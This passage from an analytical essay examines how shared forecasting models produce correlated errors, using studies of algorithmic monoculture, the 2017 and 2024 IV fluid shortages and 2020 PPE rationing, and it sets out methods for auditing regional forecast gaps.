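*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, testing three systems on each of three tasks across 11 datasets. On one speech dataset, the systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If the failures were independent, all three systems would fail on 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. All 11 datasets showed more joint failures than independence would predict.

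Improving the systems did little for the people whom every system failed. Cases that both of the other systems got wrong made up 27% of those a system could have improved, but on average only 10% of the cases it did improve. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for classifying the sentiment of reviews fixed 78 failures common to all three systems but created 78 new ones.

These results suggest that buying from different suppliers may not protect a remote region. But some recordings may be too unclear for any system, and demand in some regions may be too irregular for any forecaster. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. A joint failure harms a hospital equally whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If demand is unpredictable, a second model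 can't forecast it either, though spare stock can still cover it.

Evidence about a shared supplier comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one company's algorithms. Fortune (2026) names the company as Pymetrics and reports that there were 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended 4% for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. A similar pattern could occur in supply if a region's hospital, wholesaler and carrier all used one supplier's forecasts. Supply differs from hiring, though, because a forecast can be slightly low, whereas rejection is a yes-or-no decision, and because a nurse can phone the depot to ask for more.

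The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set with more answer options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

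Voting among models is also less useful when they agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often didn't select it.

These tests measure knowledge, not demand for goods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is a little more relevant because it covers forecasts of events. It found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The result matters for planners who use language models, but it is weak evidence about a conventional model trained on a hospital's orders.

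### Correlated errors among time-series models

*Nexus* (2026) tested six pretrained time-series models, including Chronos-2, which AWS uses in its planning tool. The models forecast weather, electricity demand, share prices and commodity prices without further training. The average correlation between their errors ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across the four areas. A freight company and a hospital that chose different models from this group might therefore still make similar forecasting errors.

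Part of this correlation comes from surprises in the outcome that affect every model's error. If a sudden heatwave raises electricity demand, every forecast made before it will be too low. Suppose the variance of such surprises is nine times the variance of each model's own mistakes. The error correlation would then be 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, even if the models had nothing in common.

*Nexus* compared different models that forecast the same quantity, whereas a model shared by freight and hospital supply forecasts two different quantities. These change unexpectedly together only when one event affects both, so the correlation could be well below 0.9 in an ordinary week and rise sharply during a flood.

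Some evidence suggests that one model's errors can move together across different series. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, describe earlier work by Ma and Fildes on leading entries to the M5 sales forecasting competition. The pooled models' errors rose and fell together across products, which made their forecasts of total sales unreliable. Those products all came from one retailer, and none of these studies compares freight errors with hospital errors.

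### A tree model used outside its training range

Islam and Mohammed's own study is about a different risk of reusing a model. They work at Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. They trained tree models on the monthly spending of 5,658 individual buyers, but when they used those models to forecast the marketplace's total spending, the forecasts were 30 to 50 times too low.

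A decision tree sorts each new case into a group of training records and predicts the average of that group. A single tree therefore can't predict more than the largest value in its training data. Boosted trees such as XGBoost have no exact limit of this kind, but none of the models in the study exceeded it when forecasting a total. If the true total is g times the largest training value, the forecast is too low by at least

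1 − 1/g.

The model could not forecast more than the spending of Field Nation's largest buyer. Field Nation's total was about eight times that amount, so the forecast had to be at least 87.5% too low. The measured error was larger, at 97.8%, because the model's highest prediction was an average of several large values and fell well below the largest one. In a test on artificial data, the error was 34% even though the total was only 1.15 times the largest training value.

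In this case the total fails, whereas the usual concern with pooled models is small regions. The same problem could arise when a shared model moves from one sector to the other. Suppose a freight company trains a tree model on depots that handle up to 500 boxes a week, and a hospital group that needs 1,000 boxes a week adopts it unchanged. The model would forecast no more than 500 boxes, which is at least 50% too low.

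Forecasters already know how to prevent this. They divide each series by its own average before training and multiply the forecast by that average afterwards. This scaling reduced the error on Field Nation's total to 5.4%. When the model had to use its own forecasts as inputs for later months, the error rose to 8.2%. Forecasting the change from the same month a year earlier gave errors of about 11% in both tests. Islam and Mohammed say that they didn't invent scaling, and a careful team would probably have used it from the start.

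Scaling helps less in a region with poor records. A new clinic has no average demand to divide by. If stockouts have hidden part of a clinic's demand, scaling bases the forecast on an average that is too low.

### The case for sharing

The best argument for sharing a model is that a remote hospital may have few records of its own, while a carrier that has served the district for ten years knows when the road floods and whether the population is growing. A shared model could use this information in the hospital's forecasts. It could also plan both services together, reserving space on a lorry when it forecasts a shortage at the hospital. Two separate models would have to exchange forecasts to do this.

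*Algorithmic Pluralism* notes that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems. For a small health service, the realistic alternative to a shared model may be a spreadsheet like Sierra Leone's old one. The spreadsheet's errors may be independent of the shared model's, but that helps little if they are far larger.

A shared model is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm's ranking than when outcomes depend on the interaction of many algorithms. In freight and hospital supply, an auditor could check one model for regional gaps, and one repair would help every user. But a bad update would reach every user just as quickly.

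Hedden and Raghavan also reject the idea that sharing necessarily excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether firms use one algorithm or 90. Similarly, if a depot is 100 units short of what its regions need, at least 100 units of demand will go unmet under any model. This argument holds when stock is the limit, but not when the forecast itself causes the shortage, as in the two-region example. It also doesn't help a region whose demand the shared model always underestimates.

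Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms can provide more information than a single one of similar quality. They suggest combining the algorithms into one shared system, which can do at least as well as using them separately, although they doubt that this is always practical. For supply, that would mean sharing a combination of several forecasts instead of a single model.

On balance, freight and hospital services have good reasons to share records and perhaps forecasting software. It is harder to justify making emergency transport depend on the same forecast as the hospital's stock. A carrier could avoid this by reserving a fixed amount of lorry space for urgent medical deliveries, whatever the model predicts. That would cost money in quiet weeks but wouldn't require a second model.

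### When a second model adds independence

A second model helps more when its errors are less correlated with those of the first. If two unbiased models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √((1 + ρ)/2). The error falls by 29% if the correlation is zero, 16% if it is 0.4, and 2.5% if it is 0.9.

Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. With 28 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the typical error by 22%, about as much as averaging 1.6 independent models would. The COVID-19 hub combined 28 models over its first year and a half, and its forecast was only 1% more accurate than the best single model. Combining them was still useful because nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

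Dudley and Eisenberg overstate what 28 independent models could achieve. They divide the error by 28 and get a 97% improvement on a simple baseline. Averaging divides the variance by 28 but the typical error by only √28, so the improvement would be about 82%. Their main point still holds, since the hub's actual improvement was only 34%.

They recommend judging a new model by what it adds to the existing forecasts, as long as it also beats a simple baseline. Suppose a remote clinic needs 100 units and its current model forecasts 60. A second model trained on the same orders forecasts 65, while one based on local population forecasts 145. The population model has the larger error, but averaging it with the current model gives 102.5, while averaging the two order-based models gives 62.5. Real errors rarely cancel this closely, but using a different source of data at least makes it possible for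 them to cancel.

*Nexus* used a language model to make forecasts from reports of relevant events. On weather and electricity, the errors of these forecasts had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.51 with those of the pretrained models. Combining event-based forecasts with a purely numerical one cut the error by 21% for weather and 13% for electricity, compared with the best single forecast in the combination. For share and commodity prices, where the reports were less informative, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.88 and the gains were small. A hospital could try the same approach with reports of road closures and outbreaks. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the language models in the best combinations were both accurate and different from one another.

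With a second model, planners can also treat disagreement between the two forecasts as a warning, but agreement is less informative. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, warns that AI systems with the same blind spots can appear to confirm each other's answers. Two models trained on a clinic's incomplete orders may agree on a forecast that is too low, because neither was trained on the missing demand.

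Before relying on a second model, an operator can count the weeks in which hospital supply and freight both fell short in the same region. Fifty regions tracked for a year give 2,600 regional weeks. When each service falls short in 5% of them, the operator should expect six or seven joint failures if the two services fail independently, and about 81 if their failures have a correlation of 0.6. One storm can affect many regions, so the operator should also check whether most of the joint failures came from a single event.

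## Why the gap goes unnoticed until a crisis

In the two-region example, the remote region needs 100 units a week and the depot sends 60 in routine deliveries. Suppose the region's staff make up the other 40 each week by getting 25 from the depot through emergency orders and borrowing 15 from a mission hospital outside the network, so no patient goes without. The forecasting system uses only routine deliveries, so it forecasts 60 again the following week.

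Then an epidemic doubles the region's need to 200 units, but the depot still sends 60. The mission hospital has nothing left to lend, and the lorries that used to bring emergency orders are full of delayed freight.

| | Ordinary week | Crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| Remote region's need | 100 | 200 |
| Routine delivery | 60 | 60 |
| Borrowing and emergency orders | 40 | 0 |
| Remote fill rate | 100% | 30% |
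| City's need, met in full | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| National fill rate | 100% | 93% |

The epidemic accounts for 100 of the 140 missing units, and the old forecast error for the other 40. If the depot had sent 100 units all along, the remote fill rate in the crisis would have been 50%, which is still a severe shortage. A shortage in a crisis therefore doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was bad beforehand.

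### Totals across regions and weeks

A national fill rate of 93% may worry a manager, who still can't tell from it where the shortage is. If every region had received that share of its need, the remote region would have lacked 13 units instead of 140. An alert set to trigger below 90% would not go off even if the remote region received nothing, because the city's 1,900 units are 90.5% of the total.

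Averaging over time has a similar effect. In a year with 50 ordinary weeks and two crisis weeks, the national fill rate is 99.7% and the remote region's is 94.8%. A dashboard that separates the regions can therefore still hide two weeks at 30% if it reports only yearly averages.

Throughput can even reach a record during a shortage. The Health Industry Distributors Association (HIDA) represents American companies that deliver medical products to hospitals and clinics. According to HIDA's *Medical Products Distributors Delivered A Record 51 Billion PPE Units in 2020* (2021), its members delivered 1,200% more N95 respirators, a type of close-fitting mask, than in 2019. The total of 51 billion units of personal protective equipment (PPE) doesn't show how much hospitals asked for and didn't get. It also counts a glove and a respirator as one unit each, so a surplus of gloves could offset a shortage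 of respirators.

### Buffers and workarounds

Spare stock delays a shortage, and planners often measure it by how many days it would last. Suppose a hospital has 200 units in its storeroom. At the recorded use of 60 units a week, the stock appears to last 23 days. At a true need of 100 units a week it lasts 14 days, and at an epidemic need of 200 it lasts seven. HIDA's *Allocations*, a rationing guide from a 2021 working group, recommends calculating this from current use instead of historical demand. That helps when use rises, but current records also omit goods that staff borrow.

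Hospitals can also reduce what they use. Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026), in *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, asked 200 members of an American critical care task force how their hospitals coped after Hurricane Helene stopped production at a large factory. Only 17 replied. Their hospitals switched medicines from drips to tablets, injected some drugs directly instead of diluting them in a bag, and told patients to drink more. These hospitals' use of intravenous (IV) fluids fell by an average of 40%.

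None of the 17 hospitals ran out completely, so a count of stockouts would have been zero. Yet 11 of them limited which patients could receive fluids, and five cancelled elective operations. (Gorgens and colleagues estimate that a 40% cut in use would stretch three days' stock by about 28 hours. It would actually last five days, which is 48 hours longer.)

After a shortage, the order history shows lower use, so a model trained on it will forecast lower demand. Some of that reduction may be right. One respondent thought that avoiding routine fluids had perhaps improved care. *Implementation of IV Push Antibiotics for Outpatients During a National Fluid Shortage* (Yagnik, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how pharmacists at Parkland Health in Dallas reviewed the antibiotics that outpatients gave themselves by drip to find those they could inject from a syringe instead. If such a change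 is safe and saves money, the hospital may never need the bags again. A planner therefore can't just add 40% back to the forecast. Someone at the hospital has to identify which reductions improved care and which left patients without fluids they needed.

Borrowing distorts the records in another way. Of the 17 hospitals, two asked a neighbouring hospital for fluids and three gave fluids to one. If a city hospital orders 15 extra units and lends them to a remote hospital, the supplier's sales records show those units as demand in the city. A model trained on sales would send the next delivery to the city hospital.

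During the COVID-19 pandemic, some purchases bypassed medical suppliers. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that American hospitals bought protective equipment from paint stores, car repair suppliers and beauty salons. The National Rural Health Association's *Rural leaders build networks to source PPE for hospitals* (2020) describes how rural hospital leaders set up their own buying networks. These purchases would appear in the hospitals' accounts but not in a distributor's order history.

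### Too few observations

A small region's figures often vary too much for a manager to interpret. If a clinic orders an emergency medicine five times a month, one missed delivery cuts its fill rate from 100% to 80%. The next month, the rate may return to 100%. The manager may reasonably treat the drop as chance, and would need many months of data to tell whether the clinic is being neglected.

Crises are rarer still. Sierra Leone's system had about three years of monthly records when it launched. If a region has a 10% chance of a severe epidemic each year, three years of records have a 73% chance of containing none. Test data held back from the same three years would usually contain none either, so the model could pass without being tested on an epidemic.

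A pooled model could learn from more epidemics, since fifty such regions would have about 15 between them in three years. This helps only if the regions respond in similar ways and their outbreak records show what they needed.

### Models that agree until conditions change

Two models can have the same error on ordinary records and give very different forecasts in a crisis. Suppose one model forecasts two units of supplies for each patient a clinic expects, while another repeats last week's use. With 50 patients every week, both forecast 100 units. When an outbreak raises the expected number of patients to 100, the first forecasts 200 units and the second still forecasts 100. A planner who has records only from ordinary weeks has no basis for choosing between them.

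*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which model the planner gets.

Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, early infections grow at the rate

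β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Early case counts reveal the difference between the two terms but not β or D separately. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 1.2 and D is 1, it is also 0.2 a day.

The two epidemics look the same at first because nearly everyone is still susceptible. Later, their course depends on βD, the number of people each patient infects at the start. The largest share of the population infected at any one time is

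1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD,

which is about 30% for the first pair of values and 1.5% for the second. In a district of 10,000 people, that is 3,000 patients at the peak or about 150. A hospital that ordered for the wrong one would have about 20 times too much or one-twentieth of what it needed.

In an epidemic simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The simulation doesn't measure how real forecasters performed. Forecasters can narrow the range of predictions with outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious, and D'Amour and colleagues say that models used for policy do this.

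The team also used real genetic data to build 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of closely related genetic variants. They trained the models on mostly British participants in a large health database. The models performed about equally well on other British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on participants classed as non-British. A model's ranking in the first group barely predicted its ranking in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135), so picking the most accurate model for British participants would have been little better for the others than picking one at random.

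With underspecification, a good model for the remote region may be among the candidates, but the ordinary test can't identify it. In the dressings example, by contrast, retraining would always give the same slope. The planner can get a first indication of underspecification by retraining with different random starts. If the remote forecasts change a lot while the total error stays the same, the records don't determine the region's demand.

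Later research suggests that the problem varies between tasks. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally good medical models could give conflicting predictions for the same patient. Larger models disagreed less when their size also made them more accurate. Combining several models and declining to predict when they disagreed reduced the conflicts further. When supply models disagree, a planner could ask the clinic what it needs.

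Ordinary accuracy is often a useful guide to accuracy under changed conditions, but researchers have measured cases where it isn't. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes how the usual straight-line relation between the two becomes a curve when models rely on a coincidental pattern in their training data. In those cases the models' predictions also agreed with each other more than their accuracy justified. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, on altered images of digits and on satellite images, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on the changed data when many training labels were wrong and the models fitted them. This reversal disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the errors.

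Clinic stock records contain many errors too, so a low test error on them deserves some suspicion. But the experiments used random labelling errors in images, while stockouts consistently lower recorded demand, and nobody has shown the same reversal for supply forecasts. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) finds the smallest deliberate test that can separate two models that match on past data. This matters to a planner who needs to tell the models apart before an epidemic.

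### Rationing by past purchases

When a product runs short, American medical suppliers usually limit each customer to a percentage of its previous orders. HIDA's guide recommends basing the limit on orders from the same quarter of the previous year, and advises distributors to pass the manufacturer's percentage on to their customers. This method discourages hoarding, leaves less for brokers to buy up and resell, and lets customers keep their agreed prices. It also accounts for seasonal changes better than the three-month averages that delayed malaria medicines in Zambia.

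However, if a region's past orders were too low, the method carries that error into the crisis. Suppose a factory closure during the epidemic cuts the depot's supply to 60% of its usual 1,960 units, or 1,176. The remote region, which has 5% of the population, now needs 200 units, and the city needs 1,900.

| Rationing rule | Units for city | Units for remote region | City fill rate | Remote fill rate |
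|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past routine orders | 1,140 | 36 | 60% | 18% |
| Population | 1,117 | 59 | 59% | 29% |
| Current need | 1,064 | 112 | 56% | 56% |

The national fill rate is 56% under all three rules. Rationing by current need instead of past orders lowers the city's fill rate by four percentage points and triples the remote region's supply. Current need is hard to determine, however, because customers may exaggerate their requests.

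A customer with no past orders gets no ration. HIDA gives the example of nursing homes that needed N95 respirators for the first time in 2020, and recommends handling such cases as exceptions. This is sensible, but it works only if the customer knows whom to ask and the supplier has stock left.

### Intravenous fluids in 2017 and 2024

In September 2017, Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, where the medical company Baxter had three IV fluid factories. *Disruption of normal saline supply chain due to a disaster* reports that Baxter stopped production at all its plants there for a month and that power returned only by November. Small bags of saline, which hospitals use to dilute medicines, were the worst affected. The study says these products were already chronically short before the storm. It follows UPMC, a large hospital system, and doesn't give the share of national supply lost or compare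 regions. HIDA's guide cites the episode as a case where suppliers rationed IV solutions, so customers received some but often less than they asked for.

Seven years later, Hurricane Helene flooded Baxter's North Cove factory in North Carolina. The plant made about 60% of the IV solutions used in the United States, a vice president of the American Hospital Association told ABC News (*IV Fluid Shortage Likely to Extend Into Early 2025*). A B. Braun factory in Florida made about another 25% (Mundell, 2024, *U.S. Scrambles to Find Hospital IV Fluids After Helene Damages NC Plant*), and within two weeks a second hurricane was heading towards it.

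Gorgens and colleagues report that Baxter rationed what remained according to each hospital's past orders and medical need. In October it raised the ration of its most sought-after fluids to 60% of normal for all customers, MedTech Dive reported. Until then, hospitals that bought directly from Baxter had received 40% and distributors had received 10%. If a distributor followed HIDA's advice and passed on the same percentage, its customers would have received a quarter of the share direct buyers got. This would have hurt small hospitals if they relied on distributors more than large ones did, but the percentages don't show whether they did. Because of medical need, Baxter raised designated children's hospitals to 100% for IV solutions and nutrition products.

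Backup suppliers helped less than hospitals might have expected. About half the hospitals in Gorgens and colleagues' survey had a backup supplier, but none got enough from it to end the shortage. Region VII DHRE's *IV Fluid Disruption Information*, a notice for health providers, explains that some of Baxter's competitors had also started rationing to protect their own stock. A hospital could therefore have its main and backup supplies restricted in the same week, even though only one factory had flooded.

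The shortage lasted into 2025. As of its 17 February update, Baxter (2025) was still waiting to lift rationing on important groups of products, and four of the 17 hospitals still had problems in March.

It is hard to tell from the survey which hospitals suffered most, because twelve of the 17 respondents worked in urban hospitals and only two in rural ones. One person told the researchers that smaller hospitals with fewer resources "tended to suffer more". That is plausible, given how the ration worked, but it is one person's impression, and the survey included very few of the staff best placed to confirm it, those at small rural hospitals.

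### Protective equipment in 2020

The pandemic shortage was different because demand rose far beyond anything in the order history. HIDA's *PPE Subject To Extreme Fluctuations In Demand* compares 2020 quantities with those in 2019 and reports a 1,018% rise for N95 respirators, somewhat below the 1,200% in HIDA's earlier press release. The last column below shows how far wrong a planner would have been who repeated the 2019 figure.

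| Product | Change from 2019 to 2020 | Error of a forecast equal to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | +1,018% | 91% too low |
| Surgical masks | +97% | 49% too low |
| Gloves | +19% | 16% too low |

If HIDA's figures are for goods delivered, the forecasts would be even further below what hospitals needed. The error changed direction in 2021, when demand for surgical masks fell by 21%. A forecast that repeated the 2020 figure would have been about 26% too high.

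Some companies did see the shortage coming. By February 2020, the distributor Owens & Minor projected that demand for protective equipment would exceed supply even if hospitals used it only at the rate of a normal flu season. *Information Provided by Medical Distribution Companies* (Maloney, 2020) reports this projection, which the company described to congressional staff. The memo, by the Democratic chair of a House committee, strongly criticises the Trump administration. It draws on voluntary conversations with six distributors, who had their own reasons to blame the government. It contains no regional forecasts, so it can't show whether the projections were worse for remote places.

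The HHS Office of Inspector General found that government plans and training exercises had focused on influenza, in which patients could be identified by their symptoms, so planners had not prepared for large numbers of diagnostic tests. But the coronavirus also spread through people without symptoms, and tests were severely short at the start. A model trained on influenza records would not have fixed this, because those records did not reflect a need for mass testing.

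The country used at least three rationing rules at once. Distributors limited each customer to a share of its past orders. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, sent out about 90% of its relevant stock in three shipments between 11 and 24 March. It used a plan based on its influenza plan, which divides supplies by population. Under Project Airbridge, which flew in equipment at public expense, distributors had to sell at least half of the equipment to "existing customers" in areas the government considered most urgent. They could sell the rest to anyone.

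Each rule left somebody out. Allocating by population reaches a clinic with no order history, but it gives a district with few patients as much per head as one with full wards. Airbridge directed goods to badly affected areas, but new customers there had no claim on the reserved half. On 16 March, distributors told officials that states were asking them to supply new emergency testing sites, for which the distributors had set aside no product.

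Evidence on hospital type comes from the inspector general's interviews with 323 hospitals in 46 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico on 23–27 March, The Hospitalist reported. Rural and remote hospitals described "special challenges" in keeping and restocking supplies, according to Good Morning America. RACmonitor's *OIG Report on Hospital Woes amid Coronavirus Pandemic Spurs Powerful Reaction* describes a hospital that had no COVID-19 patients but was using up protective equipment faster than it could replace it, because suppliers had capped its orders. These accounts describe how a ration based on past orders can fail a hospital, but they don't measure how much worse rural hospitals did.

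### Other explanations for the shortages

These shortages show what happens when buffers run out and suppliers fall back on order history. It would be wrong to cite them as failures of AI, because none of these sources attributes them to a forecasting model, and HIDA describes the rationing process as usually "highly manual".

Concentrated production explains much of the national shortage in 2024. If the North Cove plant's 60% of supply disappeared and nothing replaced it, the remaining 40% would cover only two-thirds of what hospitals needed after cutting their use by 40%. No forecast or rationing rule could have closed that gap. Reliance on foreign production similarly contributed to shortages in 2020, when countries kept equipment for their own citizens. But concentration affects every customer of the factory, so it doesn't explain why one hospital would get less than another.

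Low stocks help explain how quickly shortages reached patients. The inspector general found that hospitals and manufacturers generally kept as little stock as possible to save money. In a survey that Gorgens and colleagues cite, 54% of providers had ten days or less of IV fluids after Helene. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* counts the Helene shortage as the tenth severe shortage of IV fluids since the University of Utah began tracking them in 2001. A hospital that still holds only a few days' stock after nine earlier shortages probably lacks the money, storage space or incentive to hold more, and a better forecast wouldn't change that.

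Price mattered more in 2020. One hospital administrator said that a seller had raised the price of a face mask from 50 cents to $6. Several distributors turned down a Chinese manufacturer's equipment because it cost too much. A small hospital with little cash could be outbid even if everyone had forecast its need perfectly. Bidding could therefore leave small hospitals short and large ones supplied, but so could a model that works poorly for small hospitals, and we can't identify the cause from this pattern alone.

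Bad roads can produce that pattern too. Helene damaged the roads around the factory, which delayed supplies for everyone. Damaged roads near a remote hospital would delay only that hospital's deliveries, and this might happen in the same places where forecasts are poor.

An analyst would need each region's pre-crisis forecast error to separate a model's contribution to a shortage from other causes. If those errors helped predict which regions ran short, even among hospitals with similar stocks, suppliers, budgets and roads, the model would be a likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of these three shortages.

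### What local staff already know

Local staff can see a gap that people who read only the totals miss. A nurse who borrows dressings every Thursday already knows that deliveries are too small. In Sierra Leone, district pharmacists changed the old spreadsheet's allocations because they could see that the amounts were wrong. Rural hospital leaders in the United States knew about their shortages early enough to build their own buying networks.

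This objection is largely right, and it suggests a simple remedy. Emergency orders, loans and purchases from unusual suppliers all leave some trace, if only in a notebook or on a credit card bill, so they could be counted as demand. If the depot in the example had counted the 25 emergency units, its next forecast could have risen from 60 towards 85 without a new algorithm. The 15 borrowed units would take more effort to count, because the mission hospital is outside the network.

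Clinic staff who notice a shortage may not know how widespread it is. They can't tell whether the depot is short of stock, a lorry broke down or the forecast has been 40% too low for years. Staff in ten other small regions may have the same problem and be just as unsure of the cause. Only someone who sees all the regions can recognise the pattern, and that person usually looks at totals.

Even the distributors, who had order data from across the country, didn't think they knew enough in 2020 to decide where protective equipment should go. *Recommendation to Prioritize Localities or Care Settings for PPE Supplies*, a letter their association, HIDA, sent to the federal emergency agency on 28 March, asked the government to direct equipment to the places with the greatest need. The companies could see what each customer had bought, but not the shortages that hospitals knew about. In June, agency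 officials told congressional staff that distributors outside Project Airbridge still had no industry-wide guidance on where needs were most urgent, apart from what they saw on the news.

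## Measuring regional gaps in recorded results

A regional gap is a difference in forecast error or fill rate between regions served by the same model. An operator with delivery records for the whole network can look for such a gap before a crisis exposes it. The auditor first chooses the regions and the outcome to compare, then calculates the error and fill rate in each region and estimates how uncertain those figures are. Next, the auditor compares the regions and looks for causes.

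### Choosing the regions

Regional boundaries alone can create a gap or hide one. Suppose four districts lie along a road and each needs 100 units a week. The two at the ends receive 100 each, and the two in the middle receive 60.

| Grouping | Fill rates | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Western pair, eastern pair | 80%, 80% | 0 points |
| West end, middle pair, east end | 100%, 60%, 100% | 40 points |

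The deliveries are the same in both rows. Geographers call the effect of boundaries on results the modifiable areal unit problem, and *Spatial Fairness* (2024) gives gerrymandering as a familiar example. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) describes redrawing a map's districts to meet a fairness objective. If an operator redraws only the map in its audit, the fairness score may improve even though no clinic receives more supplies.

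The auditor can reduce this risk by fixing the boundaries before seeing the results and by repeating the audit on several maps. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xie and colleagues score a model on many maps and average the variance between areas. An average over many maps can still dilute a shortage in a small area if only a few of the maps isolate that area, so it helps to look at the individual maps too.

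Measuring gaps by area also requires assigning each person to a place, but someone may live in one district, work in another and collect medicine in a third. Lettich and colleagues therefore link people to every area where they regularly spend time. In tests on thousands of artificial datasets, they could reliably detect which people a model treated differently, but how precisely they could locate the problem depended on the size of the map's cells. In Sierra Leone, patients travelled to larger facilities because small clinics were often closed, so an audit by clinic location would attribute some of the villages' need to the towns.

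### Choosing the outcome

The regions with the largest forecast errors may not be the ones with the lowest fill rates. A clinic with a year's stock may have no shortage even if its forecasts are terrible. Shelves may also be empty at a clinic with perfect forecasts if a broken bridge blocks deliveries. The auditor needs both figures and should calculate them from requests, including emergency orders and loans. If error is calculated from the amount used instead, a region that uses up everything it receives can have a recorded error of zero, even if it needed more.

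Where requests are unreliable, the auditor can compare regions on a measure that doesn't require a demand figure, such as deliveries per head. Lettich and colleagues take a similar approach to a loan-approval model, comparing approval rates between groups, which requires no record of who should have received a loan. For medical supplies, however, equal deliveries per head may be the wrong target, because a district with more malaria should receive more malaria medicine.

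### Five measures of a gap

With an error eᵣ for each region, the auditor can summarise the differences in several ways. The worst-region error is the highest eᵣ. The largest difference is the highest eᵣ minus the lowest. The variance between regions is

Σ(eᵣ − ē)² / (R − 1),

where ē is the average of the regional errors and R is the number of regions. The table applies these to three invented models that each serve four regions.

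| Model | Regional errors | Worst-region error | Largest difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 40% | 30 points | 225 |
| B | 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 30 points | 225 |
| C | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 0 points | 0 |

None of the three measures distinguishes model A from model B, although B fails three regions and A fails one. Model C has no gap but is the worst of the three. An operator could also close the gap in model A by making its three good regions worse. The full list of regional errors is better than any summary, at least until there are too many regions to read.

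These measures also don't show the direction of the error. Signed bias, which the JD.com study used, shows whether a region's forecasts are too high or too low overall. In the two-region example, the city's bias is zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, while the remote region's is −40%. Bias is the quickest way to find a region that always gets too little, but it misses errors that cancel out. A clinic that gets double what it needs one month and nothing the next has a bias of zero.

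Many models also produce a forecast interval, a range that should contain actual demand a stated share of the time. Coverage is the share of weeks in which demand falls inside the interval. If a 95% interval contains demand in only 70% of a region's weeks, planners who use it to set spare stock will hold too little there. The auditor should also record the interval's width, because an interval can have high coverage just by being too wide to help planners.

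### Errors look larger where volumes are small

A small region can have a high percentage error even when no better forecast was possible. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) explains that if customers buy independently and one item at a time, sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Even a forecaster who knew the true average μ would then have a weighted error of about 0.8/√μ.

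| Average demand per period | Weighted error of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 74% |
| 4 units | 39% |
| 25 units | 16% |
| 100 units | 8% |

Tichy and colleagues would therefore call an error of about 70% excellent for a product that sells once a day, and 20% disappointing for one that sells 100 times a day. They group forecasts by predicted volume and judge each group against what is achievable at that volume. They work for Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software, and one of their test cases is the company's own product at Sainsbury's supermarkets. Their thresholds for a "good" forecast therefore aren't independent, although the arithmetic doesn't depend on their employer.

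By this standard, the remote region in the two-region example has a real problem. It needs 100 units a week, so random variation in demand explains an error of about 8%, not 40%. But if its clinics order in boxes of 20, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of 35%, because the region would average only five boxes a week, ordered at random times. Tichy and colleagues make the same exception for bathroom tiles, which a hardware shop sells rarely but in large numbers. With orders like these, a 40% error in a single week would be ordinary. A forecast that is 40% too low on average, month after month, would still be a fault, so there is good reason to report bias alongside error.

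### Why audits overstate the largest difference

Random variation also inflates the measures that compare regions. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the variance an auditor measures is, on average,

true variance between groups + average of σᵣ²,

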